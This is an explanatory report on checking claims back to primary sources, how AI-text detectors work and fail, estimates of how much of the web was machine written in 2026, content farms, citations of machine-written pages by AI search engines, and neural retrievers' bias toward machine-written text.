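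A reader who searches the web to check a machine-written page may first see another model's answer. When Aral and colleagues ran American queries on Google in 2025, 67% returned an AI Overview. They found that these overviews varied less than ordinary results in every subject category and drew on more low-credibility sources. They worry that people will lose the habit of opening several tabs and comparing what they find. A lateral reader should at least scroll past the overview and prefer sources that had their own access to the facts.

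### Tracing a claim to its origin

The surest way to reach such a source is to trace the claim to its primary source, meaning the document, dataset or first-hand report where the information originated. For example, many sites have written about the browser experiment by Agarwal and Sen. The marketing site Karooya states that hiding AI Overviews "increased organic clicks by 39.8%". (Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid results.) Suppose an AI answer repeats that figure and cites the post. The post exists and supports the claim word for word.

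The reader first notes exactly what the claim compares, here clicks with overviews hidden and clicks with overviews shown. She then looks for the post's source for the claim. Karooya credits Agarwal and Sen, so the post is second-hand, and she searches for their names next.

That search turns up other reports, including one from PPC Land, a site that covers online advertising. It gives the same 39.8%, but as the amount by which clicks fell when an overview appeared. Reading ten more articles would not settle what the number measures, since they would all depend on the same experiment and some might have copied from each other.

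She then checks what the researchers themselves wrote. Their ProMarket article, like PPC Land, gives 39.8% as a fall. The April draft of their paper has the underlying figures, so she can calculate the change herself. Going from 0.61 clicks per search to 0.38 is a fall of 38%, but going from 0.38 to 0.61 is a rise of about 60%. Karooya presented the size of the fall as a rise, which understated the effect of hiding overviews by a third. It made the same mistake with searches that end without a click. Overviews increase those by about a third, but hiding overviews reduces them by only a quarter.

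The draft, which is labelled preliminary, gives the figure as 38%, while later accounts give 39.8%. PPC Land reports that Agarwal and Sen posted the paper on 3 April 2026 and revised it on 17 June. The newer figure appears in Agarwal's abstract for a July seminar (Agarwal, 2026). Readers can attribute the difference to the revision, and should say which version they are quoting.

She can also check the plan that the researchers registered. The registry published the entry, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), on 9 January, two days after recruitment began. It describes the same browser extension and random assignment, though the researchers planned for about 1,500 participants and 1,065 took part. The plan can't confirm the result, but it makes it less likely that Agarwal and Sen settled on their question after seeing the data. The figure originates in the paper, so she has no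 earlier source to check.

The reader never needed to know whether a person or a language model had written Karooya's post. But she had to go through half a dozen pages and do some arithmetic to check a single number, which, judging by the click data, is far more effort than most people will make. She was also lucky that the post named its source. Many pages name none, or cite another page that names none. When a trail ends at such a page, the reader has found only the oldest copy she could reach, and she has no good reason to accept the claim, however many sites repeat it.

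## How much of the web is machine written, and how reliably can it be detected?

AI-text detectors are more useful for estimating how much of the web is machine written than for judging a single page. Researchers run them on millions of pages, and if they know that a detector wrongly flags about 3% of human-written pages, they can subtract those pages from the total. A reader whose search for a primary source ends at an anonymous page might run its text through a detector too, but if the page is flagged, she can't tell whether it is one of the errors.

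### Two kinds of detector

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors over 5.1 million web pages. One was a trained classifier and the other a perplexity ratio, which are the two main kinds of detector.

Developers build a classifier by collecting human texts, having language models write or edit similar ones, and training a neural network to tell them apart. Visokay and colleagues used a classifier from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection but has released this smaller model for anyone to run. Pangram built it on a small language model from Meta and trained it on human texts paired with versions by models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. It scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), with machine-edited texts in between. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody has described, but it may do badly on kinds of text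 that were missing from its training. The open Pangram model detected only 36% of the machine-written texts in a test set of languages other than English.

A perplexity ratio needs no labelled examples. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, word by word. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose words that other models also rate as likely. But the subject matters too. A model asked for a story about a beekeeping astronaut will use unlikely words, and a person writing a cookie notice will use very likely ones. Binoculars, a detector that Hans and colleagues released in 2024, allows for this by using two closely related models:

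score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator of the score is how unlikely the words on the page are, on average, according to one model. The denominator is the same measure for the words a second model would have predicted in the same places. If the actual words average 2.4 and the predicted words average 3.0, the score is 0.80. A low score suggests that a model wrote the text, and 0.80 is below one commonly used threshold of 0.902.

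The detector Binoculars can mistake human writing for machine writing if language models have memorised the text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used Binoculars to classify whole websites, and the detector flagged htmlbible.com, which hosts the Bible. The Bible appears so often in training data that models can predict its text closely.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags. Visokay and colleagues measured almost the same sensitivity for the open Pangram model (72.0%) and Binoculars (72.7%) on RAID, a benchmark that consists largely of text from 2023-era models. But open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a language model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. A researcher who uses Binoculars will therefore count far fewer AI-assisted pages than one who uses open Pangram.

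Binoculars has also become less reliable. In 2025, He and Govindan used it to identify nearly all the sites they had made with Wix's AI website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers made 67 new sites, and their system missed every one. The score of a typical new site was 0.97, up from 0.86. They then made seven sites with each of nine language models released in 2026. The system missed all the sites made by five of the models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

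Pangram's commercial classifier did much better. He and Govindan tested it on 660 blog posts from the new Wix sites and 660 web pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. This was fairly easy because the posts were unedited and came from one website builder, while the older pages were written long before ChatGPT. The test cost about $100, and they estimate that checking 100,000 sites this way would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 using Binoculars, so large studies tend to use the weaker detectors.

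### Is there a limit to detection?

Detectors may not be able to keep up with better models forever. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on the performance of any detector. The more machine and human text overlap, the lower the limit. They measured overlap by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if machines and people produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

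Every detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts in that set can exceed the share of human texts by at most TV. A detector that flags 69% of machine texts and 1% of human ones is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.68. Averaging the highest possible sensitivity over all false-positive rates, from 0 to 1, gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

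AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The limit on AUROC depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human text, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. No detector can exceed 0.875 when TV is 0.5, or 0.595 when TV is 0.1. As models get better at imitating human writing, TV should fall, and the limit will fall too.

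The theorem is sound, but it doesn't give the value of TV for real web pages. Binoculars failed on recent models, but Pangram's classifier succeeded on the same Wix posts, so Binoculars' failure isn't evidence that detection has reached the limit.

The limit also assumes a single text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection becomes easier with more text from the same source. Unless human and machine texts have identical distributions, the total variation distance between collections of n human texts and n machine texts approaches 1 as n grows. The number of texts needed increases roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts, so halving TV requires about four times as many texts. A detector that is right 60% of the time is of little use on a single text, but its majority verdict on 101 independent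 texts by one author will be right about 98% of the time. A longer text helps for the same reason, although its sentences are not independent.

DeGenTWeb (He and Govindan) scores 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and gives a simple classifier the distribution of the scores. Each error rate reported here is the 90th percentile across 30 trials with different training sites. With one page per site, the system missed 15.2% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of human-written ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

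Scoring more pages helps only if the detector doesn't make the same error on each. Visokay and colleagues found that open Pangram's false positives clustered on particular sites, apparently because it reacted to the site's template rather than to the writing. It could therefore wrongly flag all 15 pages that share a template. Scoring 15 pages also didn't help Binoculars with the new Wix sites, because it scored nearly all of them as human. Someone checking a citation often has only one page by the author.

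### From flagged pages to a true share

The share of pages that a detector flags is not the share that are machine written. Some flagged pages are false positives, and some machine-written pages go unflagged. If p is the true share, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

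Suppose a detector with 69% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 17.3% of pages. The correction puts the machine-written share at (0.173 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.69 + 0.99 − 1), or 24%. The flagged share is too low here because missed machine-written pages outnumber wrongly flagged human ones. When machine-written pages are rare, false positives outnumber misses and the flagged share is too high. If the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed specificity is wrong or the sample is too small.

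The correction is only as accurate as its inputs, and detectors often do worse on the web than on the benchmarks used to test them. Visokay and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. They then ran the detectors on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online was machine written. Binoculars flagged 3.0% of the English pages. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

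Sensitivity is harder to measure because no one has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages. Visokay and colleagues had to rely on benchmarks, and left out those that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including those benchmarks would have raised open Pangram's measured sensitivity on fully machine-written English text from 73% to 90%, and made the corrected estimate of the machine-written share about a fifth too low.

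### What a flag means for one page

The same quantities give the probability that a single flagged or unflagged page is machine written. If 2,400 of 10,000 pages (24%) are machine written, the detector from the illustration above flags 1,656 of them and 76 of the 7,600 human-written pages, so a flagged page is machine written about 96% of the time. The detector misses the other 744 machine-written pages, which make up about 9% of the 8,268 unflagged pages.

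These results depend heavily on the kind of page. The table below repeats the calculation with the specificities Visokay and colleagues measured on old web pages and the machine-written shares they estimated for 2026. The results are still illustrative because the sensitivities come from benchmarks or are assumed.

| Detector and page | Share machine written | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged page is machine written | Unflagged page is machine written |
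|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 24% | 69% | 99% | 96% | 9% |
| Open Pangram, English page | 24% | 69% | 95.5% | 83% | 9% |
| Open Pangram, .gov page | 5.8% | 69% | 96.6% | 56% | 2% |
| Open Pangram, page in English and another language | 20.2% | 69% | 71.5% | 38% | 10% |
| Pangram 4 (commercial), any page | 24% | 87% | 99.99% | over 99.9% | 4% |

A government page flagged by the open detector is only slightly more likely to be machine written than not, and a flagged bilingual page is more likely to be human written. Pangram's commercial product looks far more reliable. It flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and its results on RAID imply a sensitivity of about 87%. These figures may overstate its reliability, because Pangram may well have trained its classifier on old web pages as examples of human writing, and people writing in 2026 may have picked up some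 habits from language models. Even so, a flag from the best commercial detector is strong evidence that an ordinary page is machine written.

A detector's flag does not prove that a machine wrote a text. In October 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have not announced a conclusion. Nobody knows how likely a prize-winning story is to be machine written before a detector is run, and the share of machine-written pages on the web is a poor estimate. A detector's score also cannot distinguish an author who generated a text from one who had a model polish it.

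### Estimates for 2026

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate of the total. They drew pages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026, in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot roughly once a month. They sampled up to 20,000 domains per snapshot, including many of the most prominent ones, and reweighted the results to represent all pages. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text after software had removed menus and other clutter. They treated text as machine written if a language model had generated or revised it. They built a statistical model that estimates the detectors' errors separately for different languages, lengths and types of site, instead of applying the correction formula once.

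By this method, 23.6% of pages contained machine-written text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year before that. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

The share of pages containing machine-written text also depended on how central a site is to the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with links from other domains, especially well-linked ones. In the top tier of about 900 domains, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text. The share was 27.5% in the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all domains, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofer. Differences in language, length and domain ending explained very little of this gap.

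The interval around the whole-web estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the uncertainty. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages could mean more machine-written text or more false positives from the detector. The data cannot fully separate the two, so Visokay and colleagues assumed that each detector's specificity changed only once. In a small pilot where they let it drift continuously, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their model also estimates a share of about 2% for December 2021, when it should have been close to zero, so some false positives probably remain in the total.

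The estimate effectively rests on open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, added little protection. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, and the model gave its verdicts almost no weight. That fits what He and Govindan found with newer language models.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, ran the same open Pangram model on a simpler sample of 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. The detector flagged 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Across the 2026 samples, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .gov figure comes from 669 pages, of which the detector flagged only about five.

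In Pew's July sample, 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 were flagged as machine written. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same share among new websites in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, using a different archive. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date, so its 35% comes from at most 1,500 pages. Dated pages include many news articles and blog posts, so they may not resemble the rest of the web.

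Pew Research Center did not correct for detector error, but it ran 62,370 of its pages through a second detector, a commercial Pangram model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, though they would often agree by chance because both leave the great majority of pages unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The two models' totals were still close.

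The researchers He and Govindan counted sites instead of pages. They called a site machine written if a language model had produced most or all of its informational prose, such as news, guides and product descriptions, with little human input. Their system classified 7.3% of 117,069 English sites in Common Crawl as mostly machine written. To test whether it ignored sites that people had written and a model had only polished, they made 328 such sites, and the system flagged at most three in any trial.

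The share was generally higher among newer sites. It was 2.0% for sites whose earliest sampled page dated from late 2022, 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025, and 20.9% for those from early 2026. The study's abstract gives 20.9% as the share of sites archived in 2026, but the figure covers only the 2,839 sites that seem to have been new that year. The apparent decline since 2025 is probably due to website owners switching to models that Binoculars cannot detect.

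Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan also searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine written. In 44% of the searches, at least one of the top ten results was from such a site.

Two-thirds of the machine-written sites in Bing's results already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023, so an old domain doesn't guarantee human-written content. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. Many sites also share an owner. He and Govindan found 18 that used the same advertising account and had together published over 290,000 posts on recipes, homes and lifestyle. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with a machine-made portrait. A reader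 who found the same cooking tip on several of these sites might think that independent sources agreed on it.

### Why the figures differ

The results range from 7% to 35%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

| Study | What it counted | Does edited text count? | Corrected for detector error? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with enough text, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | 23.6% |
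| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | Yes, if substantial | No | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Yes, if substantial | No | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with at least 15 suitable pages, 2020 to July 2026 | No | No | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | The same, but only sites new in early 2026 | No | No | 20.9% |
| He and Govindan | English sites in Bing results for how-to searches, 2025 | No | No | 13.6% |

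Within a single study, the estimated share of machine-written pages depends most on when the pages were published. Many pages on the web date from before 2022, and no recent model could have written them, so the share is much higher among new pages than among all pages. Visokay and colleagues mention a study by the marketing firm Graphite in which about half of newly published English articles were machine written, a proportion that had barely changed since early 2025. Even if that proportion stayed level, the share among all pages would keep rising as new pages accumulate.

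The largest gap to explain is between Pew's estimate of 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later, using the same archive and detector. Correcting for detector error closes little of it. Pew's model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so its specificity was about 99%. With that specificity and the illustrative sensitivity of 69%, the formula raises Pew's estimate only to 13%.

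More of the difference comes from the text given to the detector. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, such as login screens and lists of links, and removed menus and footers from the rest. They estimate that without these steps their detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but Pew's figure is 10%, which is below the range. The remaining difference may come from the detection threshold, which Pew chose to bring the open model's results into line with those of the stricter commercial version.

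The same differences affect estimates for government and university sites, where Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share at about 6% and Pew at about 1%. Neither figure is precise, because small errors in specificity greatly affect estimates this low. Both studies find far less machine-written text on these sites than on .com sites, and that comparison is more reliable than either number.

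He and Govindan's figures are lower limits. They leave out edited text, and the detector misses most text by the newest models. The sample also excludes small sites, those with fewer than 15 pages of sufficient prose, and Visokay and colleagues found that machine-written text is most common on obscure domains. About a quarter of substantial web pages seems a fair single estimate for late 2026, including pages that a person wrote and a model revised.

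Common Crawl doesn't measure the machine-written share of what people read, because it leaves out pages behind logins and counts a page with one visitor the same as a page with a million. It also doesn't directly measure the share among pages that AI systems cite.

### Counting content farms

A machine-written page may come from a careful business owner who dislikes writing. Content farms are a narrower problem, and the best-known count of them comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the tracker kept by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, includes a site if it meets four criteria:

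1. AI produces a substantial portion of its content.
2. It publishes that content without significant human oversight. Articles that contain a chatbot's error messages are typical evidence.
3. An average reader could assume that human journalists wrote it.
4. It does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard found 49 such sites in 2023, iTnews reported in *AI powering clickbait news sites*. The count had reached 1,121 by 11 November 2024, according to *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024). The tracker's update of 17 March 2026 lists 3,006 sites in 16 languages.

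These sites usually have generic names and publish dozens of articles a day. One called News 24 claimed in October 2025 that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of half-time performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. Some sites are run for political purposes. NewsGuard (2026), in announcing a new detection service, linked 358 of the 3,006 to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

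The announcement gives a growth rate of 300 to 500 new sites a month, while the average between the counts of November 2024 and March 2026 was under 120. Content farms may well be multiplying faster, but part of the increase could come from finding sites that already existed. NewsGuard now uses Pangram's software to scan sites for machine-written text, and its analysts review the results. The announcement also lists only three criteria and leaves out the lack of human oversight. If NewsGuard has dropped that requirement in practice, it now counts some sites that would have failed the older test.

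The tracker counts only the sites NewsGuard has found and confirmed, and the true number is probably much higher. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a separate count of more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. That is five times NewsGuard's total for all languages, a gap too large for growth between March and July to explain.

NewsGuard and Pangram both have a commercial interest in the problem they measure. NewsGuard licenses its data to advertisers and AI companies, and Pangram sells detection. Pangram also gave Visokay and colleagues free use of its commercial model, though they say it had no influence on their decisions. These interests are no reason to dismiss the counts, but NewsGuard, Pew, and Visokay and colleagues all rely on Pangram's detectors, so their results are not fully independent. If the detectors tend to flag a certain style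 of human writing, all three results could be too high. He and Govindan provide better evidence that the increase is real, because they used a different detector and still found a more than tenfold rise among new sites between late 2022 and early 2025.

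## How often do AI systems cite machine-written pages, and why?

Search engines rank pages and models choose which ones to cite, so machine-written text could be more or less common among cited pages than on the web at large. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured its share among pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their detector flagged 16% of the cited pages it could read as machine-written. Allowing for the pages it missed, the true share was probably around 23%, close to the estimate for the whole web.

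### The audit of four engines

Allaham and Diakopoulos put the same 712 questions to each engine. The health and politics questions came from Search Arena's collection of real conversations, and the environment questions came from users of a chatbot that answers questions about climate reports. All the questions were in English, and the researchers removed any that were mainly about countries other than the United States. A program typed each question into each engine's website and copied the list of sources from the answer.

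The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154. The pages they could not read included PDFs, videos, images and pages that no longer opened. They ran the extracted text through Pangram's commercial detector, which classified 3,056 pages as machine written. That count excludes another 283 pages that Pangram rated only "possibly" AI.

| Engine | Different pages cited | Flagged as machine written | Published share | Flagged pages per question |
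|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 1.1 |

ChatGPT had the lowest share of flagged pages, but it cited about twice as many pages per answer as Gemini, so someone who opened every source would find about as many flagged pages with either system.

The engines' shares are not comparable with the overall 16%, which is a percentage of only the pages the researchers could read. Each engine's share is, to within a percentage point, its flagged pages divided by all the pages it cited. If the researchers could read about 73% of each engine's pages, as they could overall, the flagged share of readable pages would be about 10% for ChatGPT and about 37% for Copilot.

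Few of the flagged pages came from well-known sites. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia and the medical archive PubMed Central, received 23.8% of all citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos report that 97.1% of the flagged pages were outside those 25. That doesn't quite match their own list of domains, which has 132 flagged pages on Reddit, PubMed Central, Wikipedia and the publisher Frontiers, already 4.3% of the total. Still, only 1.3% of the cited Wikipedia pages and 4.1% of those on PubMed Central were flagged.

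The list also contains 22 domains on which the detector flagged every cited page. One of them, iere.org, had 62 flagged pages, the most of any domain listed. Five others are sections of a single site, sustainability-directory.com, that together had 99. Another, factually.co, was Copilot's most frequent machine-written source on politics, and its homepage describes it as an AI-powered research tool.

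Blocking sites like these would not help an engine much. The 35 domains with the most flagged pages account for a quarter of all flagged pages, and they include Wikipedia and Reddit. The rest are spread across many domains. Of the 6,258 domains whose pages the researchers could read, 28% had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of those had exactly one.

### What the detector missed

Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts they had generated with recent models. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. The researchers then ran a harder test on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. Pangram classified 33 as human. If all 105 were AI-generated, Pangram missed 31.4% of them, and GPTZero missed nearly as many.

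With a sensitivity of 68.6% and almost no false positives, the correction for detector error raises the flagged 16% to about 23%.

This correction assumes that a model wrote all 105 articles, which nobody has confirmed. Such sites may also copy articles that people wrote. Both detectors classified 23 of the articles as human-written. If they were right, and a model wrote the other 82, Pangram missed only 10 of those 82, and the corrected share falls to about 18%.

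The researchers also used a stricter rule in the audit than in the test, where they counted most of the articles that Pangram had labelled "mixed" as machine written. Pangram was confident about only 58 of the 105. If that fraction is the better measure of its sensitivity under the audit's rule, the corrected share rises to 29%. The test also used news sites, while many of the flagged pages were guides to health or the environment, on which the detector may do better or worse. A range of 18% to 29% seems fair for the pages the researchers could read. The share among all cited pages is probably lower, because many of the unread ones were PDFs and videos.

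Some cited pages can be identified as machine written without a detector. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, and xAI's Grok model writes its articles. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answering a little over a dozen questions, and that Anthropic's Claude had cited it too. The newspaper chose the questions itself, so its test doesn't show how often the models cite Grokipedia in ordinary use.

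### Google's AI Overviews

The audit did not cover Google's AI Overviews, which many more people see. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied them using searches where a bad answer could harm someone's health or finances. Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each page's rank in the ordinary results. The gap was widest near the top of the ranking. However, most of the difference came from cited pages that did not appear in the search results, and it is hard to say what an equal rank would be for those pages.

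One of the four researchers, Jonathan Gillham, founded Originality.ai, which sells an AI-text detector. In *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, the company's director of marketing, Lambert, describes what appears to be the same project or a closely related one. The researchers took 29,000 queries on health, finance, law and politics from a set of real Bing searches and collected Google's AI Overview and top 100 results for each. The company's own detector flagged 10.4% of the cited pages and could not classify 15.2%. Excluding the unclassified pages, as Allaham and Diakopoulos did, raises the flagged share to 12.3%.

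More than half of the citations (52%) went to pages outside the top 100 results. The detector flagged 12.8% of those pages, compared with 7.7% of the cited pages in the top 100. So a reader who opens an unfamiliar source in an overview may land on a page she would never have reached by scrolling through the results, and such pages are more likely to be machine written.

### Cited pages and search results

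Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* compares how often machine-written pages appear in ChatGPT and Perplexity citations and in Google results. Graphite is a marketing firm with a commercial interest in which kinds of writing succeed in search engines and chatbots. In June 2025 it collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords. It also turned 1,000 keywords into questions, put them to ChatGPT and Perplexity, and collected the citations. It kept only articles and lists in English, and counted one as machine written if Surfer's detector attributed more than half of the text to AI.

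By this measure, 14% of the articles in Google's results were machine written, compared with 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and 18% of those cited by Perplexity. Graphite had found that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for these errors lowers the shares to about 10% for Google and 14.5% for each chatbot. The detector probably misses more than 0.6% of articles written by other models, so the true figures may be higher.

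Graphite's figure of 18% for ChatGPT is well above the 7.3% in the later audit. The two studies counted different kinds of pages, since Graphite excluded the government pages and research papers that ChatGPT often cites on health and climate. Graphite's keywords also covered subjects such as productivity and cryptocurrency, where machine-written articles are especially common.

In Google's results, machine-written articles tended to rank below human ones and made up only 7% of the articles in first place. Graphite also compared one randomly chosen article of each kind for keywords where both appeared. The human article ranked higher on average, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

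Graphite's estimate that about half of new articles are machine written may overstate the share across the whole web. As Axios pointed out in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), some sites with paywalls block the archive that Graphite samples, and most of what those sites publish is presumably written by people. Cited pages also include many from before ChatGPT. Still, the gap between half of new articles and a seventh of search results suggests that Google's ranking filters out much machine-written text, whether or not it is designed to. The chatbots, which also rely on search, seem to cite somewhat more of it.

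### Search models that prefer machine-written text

Some of the search models that researchers use rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai and colleagues (2023) discovered this tendency and called it source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. These models are neural retrievers, which convert a query and a passage into vectors (long lists of numbers) and score the passage by how closely the two vectors match.

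Researchers test for source bias by having a language model rewrite every passage in a collection without changing its meaning. They mix the rewrites with the originals and run a set of queries. Since both versions of a passage answer a query equally well, an unbiased retriever should put each first about equally often. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with ANCE, an older retriever, on a collection of scientific abstracts. ANCE put the machine version of a correct passage first for 24.7% of queries and the human version first for 15.3%.

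Dai and colleagues suggested that machine-written text is more focused and contains less noise, which makes its meaning easier to match. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, proposed more specifically that retrievers give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text with predictable wording.

The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, so a lower temperature gives more predictable text. The passages written at lower temperatures had lower perplexity and received higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections.

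A rewrite can also change the meaning slightly, so Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of perplexity in a second way. They predicted each passage's perplexity only from whether a person or a model had written it, then measured how the predicted perplexity related to the score. The expected negative effect appeared in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection and was statistically significant in 10. But this method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. Machine-written passages also differ from human ones in length and vocabulary, and the method would attribute the effects of those differences to perplexity.

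Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation on pairs of passages. If a retriever favors predictable text, it should usually give a higher score to whichever version of a passage it can predict more easily. The retrievers did so about half the time, as expected by chance. For one of them, Contriever, the figure on scientific abstracts was only 42.2%. Perplexity may differ between human and machine text on average, but it is a poor predictor of which version a retriever will score higher.

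### What relevance labels teach

Developers usually train a neural retriever first on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tune it on queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, so that it learns to score those passages above others. The most widely used set of such pairs is MS MARCO, which Microsoft assembled from Bing searches. Nearly all the retrievers in the early studies of source bias had been fine-tuned on it.

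Xion and Nejdl therefore compared versions of the same retriever trained in different ways. The table gives the results for Contriever on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries with answers from Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning | Human version of the correct passage first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Natural Questions, human passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
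| Natural Questions, machine rewrites | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Fine-tuning on MS MARCO switched Contriever's preference from human text to machine text, while training on the human passages of Natural Questions gave it a very strong preference for human text. The last row shows that the authorship of the training passages also matters. Xion and Nejdl warn that future retrievers trained on a web full of machine-written pages will learn to favour such pages.

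The paper describes MS MARCO's effect as consistent, but its results are more mixed. Across four retrievers and two collections, fine-tuning on MS MARCO shifted the retrievers' preference towards machine text in five of eight cases and towards human text in the other three. Three of the retrievers also became much worse at finding the right passage, so something may have gone wrong in their training.

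A larger study supports the main finding. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They scored the top five results by subtracting the weighted share of machine passages from the weighted share of human passages, giving more weight to higher-ranked results. The score runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human).

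The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though not always significantly. Most scores lay between −0.02 and −0.2. A score of −0.1 means that machine passages hold 55% of the weighted places and human passages 45%. The other eight retrievers had no common preference. One general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 collections.

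Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three retrievers that had never seen relevance labels. On MS MARCO itself, Contriever's score fell from +0.280 to +0.012, so human passages went from 64% of the weighted places to just over half. Across the three retrievers and 14 collections, the score moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 cases. In most of the exceptions, the retriever had already preferred machine text. On HotpotQA, for example, Contriever went from −0.273 to −0.004. After fine-tuning, 38 of the 42 scores were negative, mostly by small amounts.

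The labels seem to have this effect because relevant passages differ from other passages in more than relevance. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more fluent than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever in training gets credit for anything that separates relevant passages from the others, so it can learn a score of roughly this form:

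score ≈ match in meaning + surface features of the passage

The second part does not depend on the query. It helps a little in training, and later it gives a small bonus to any passage with the same polish, including one that a language model wrote.

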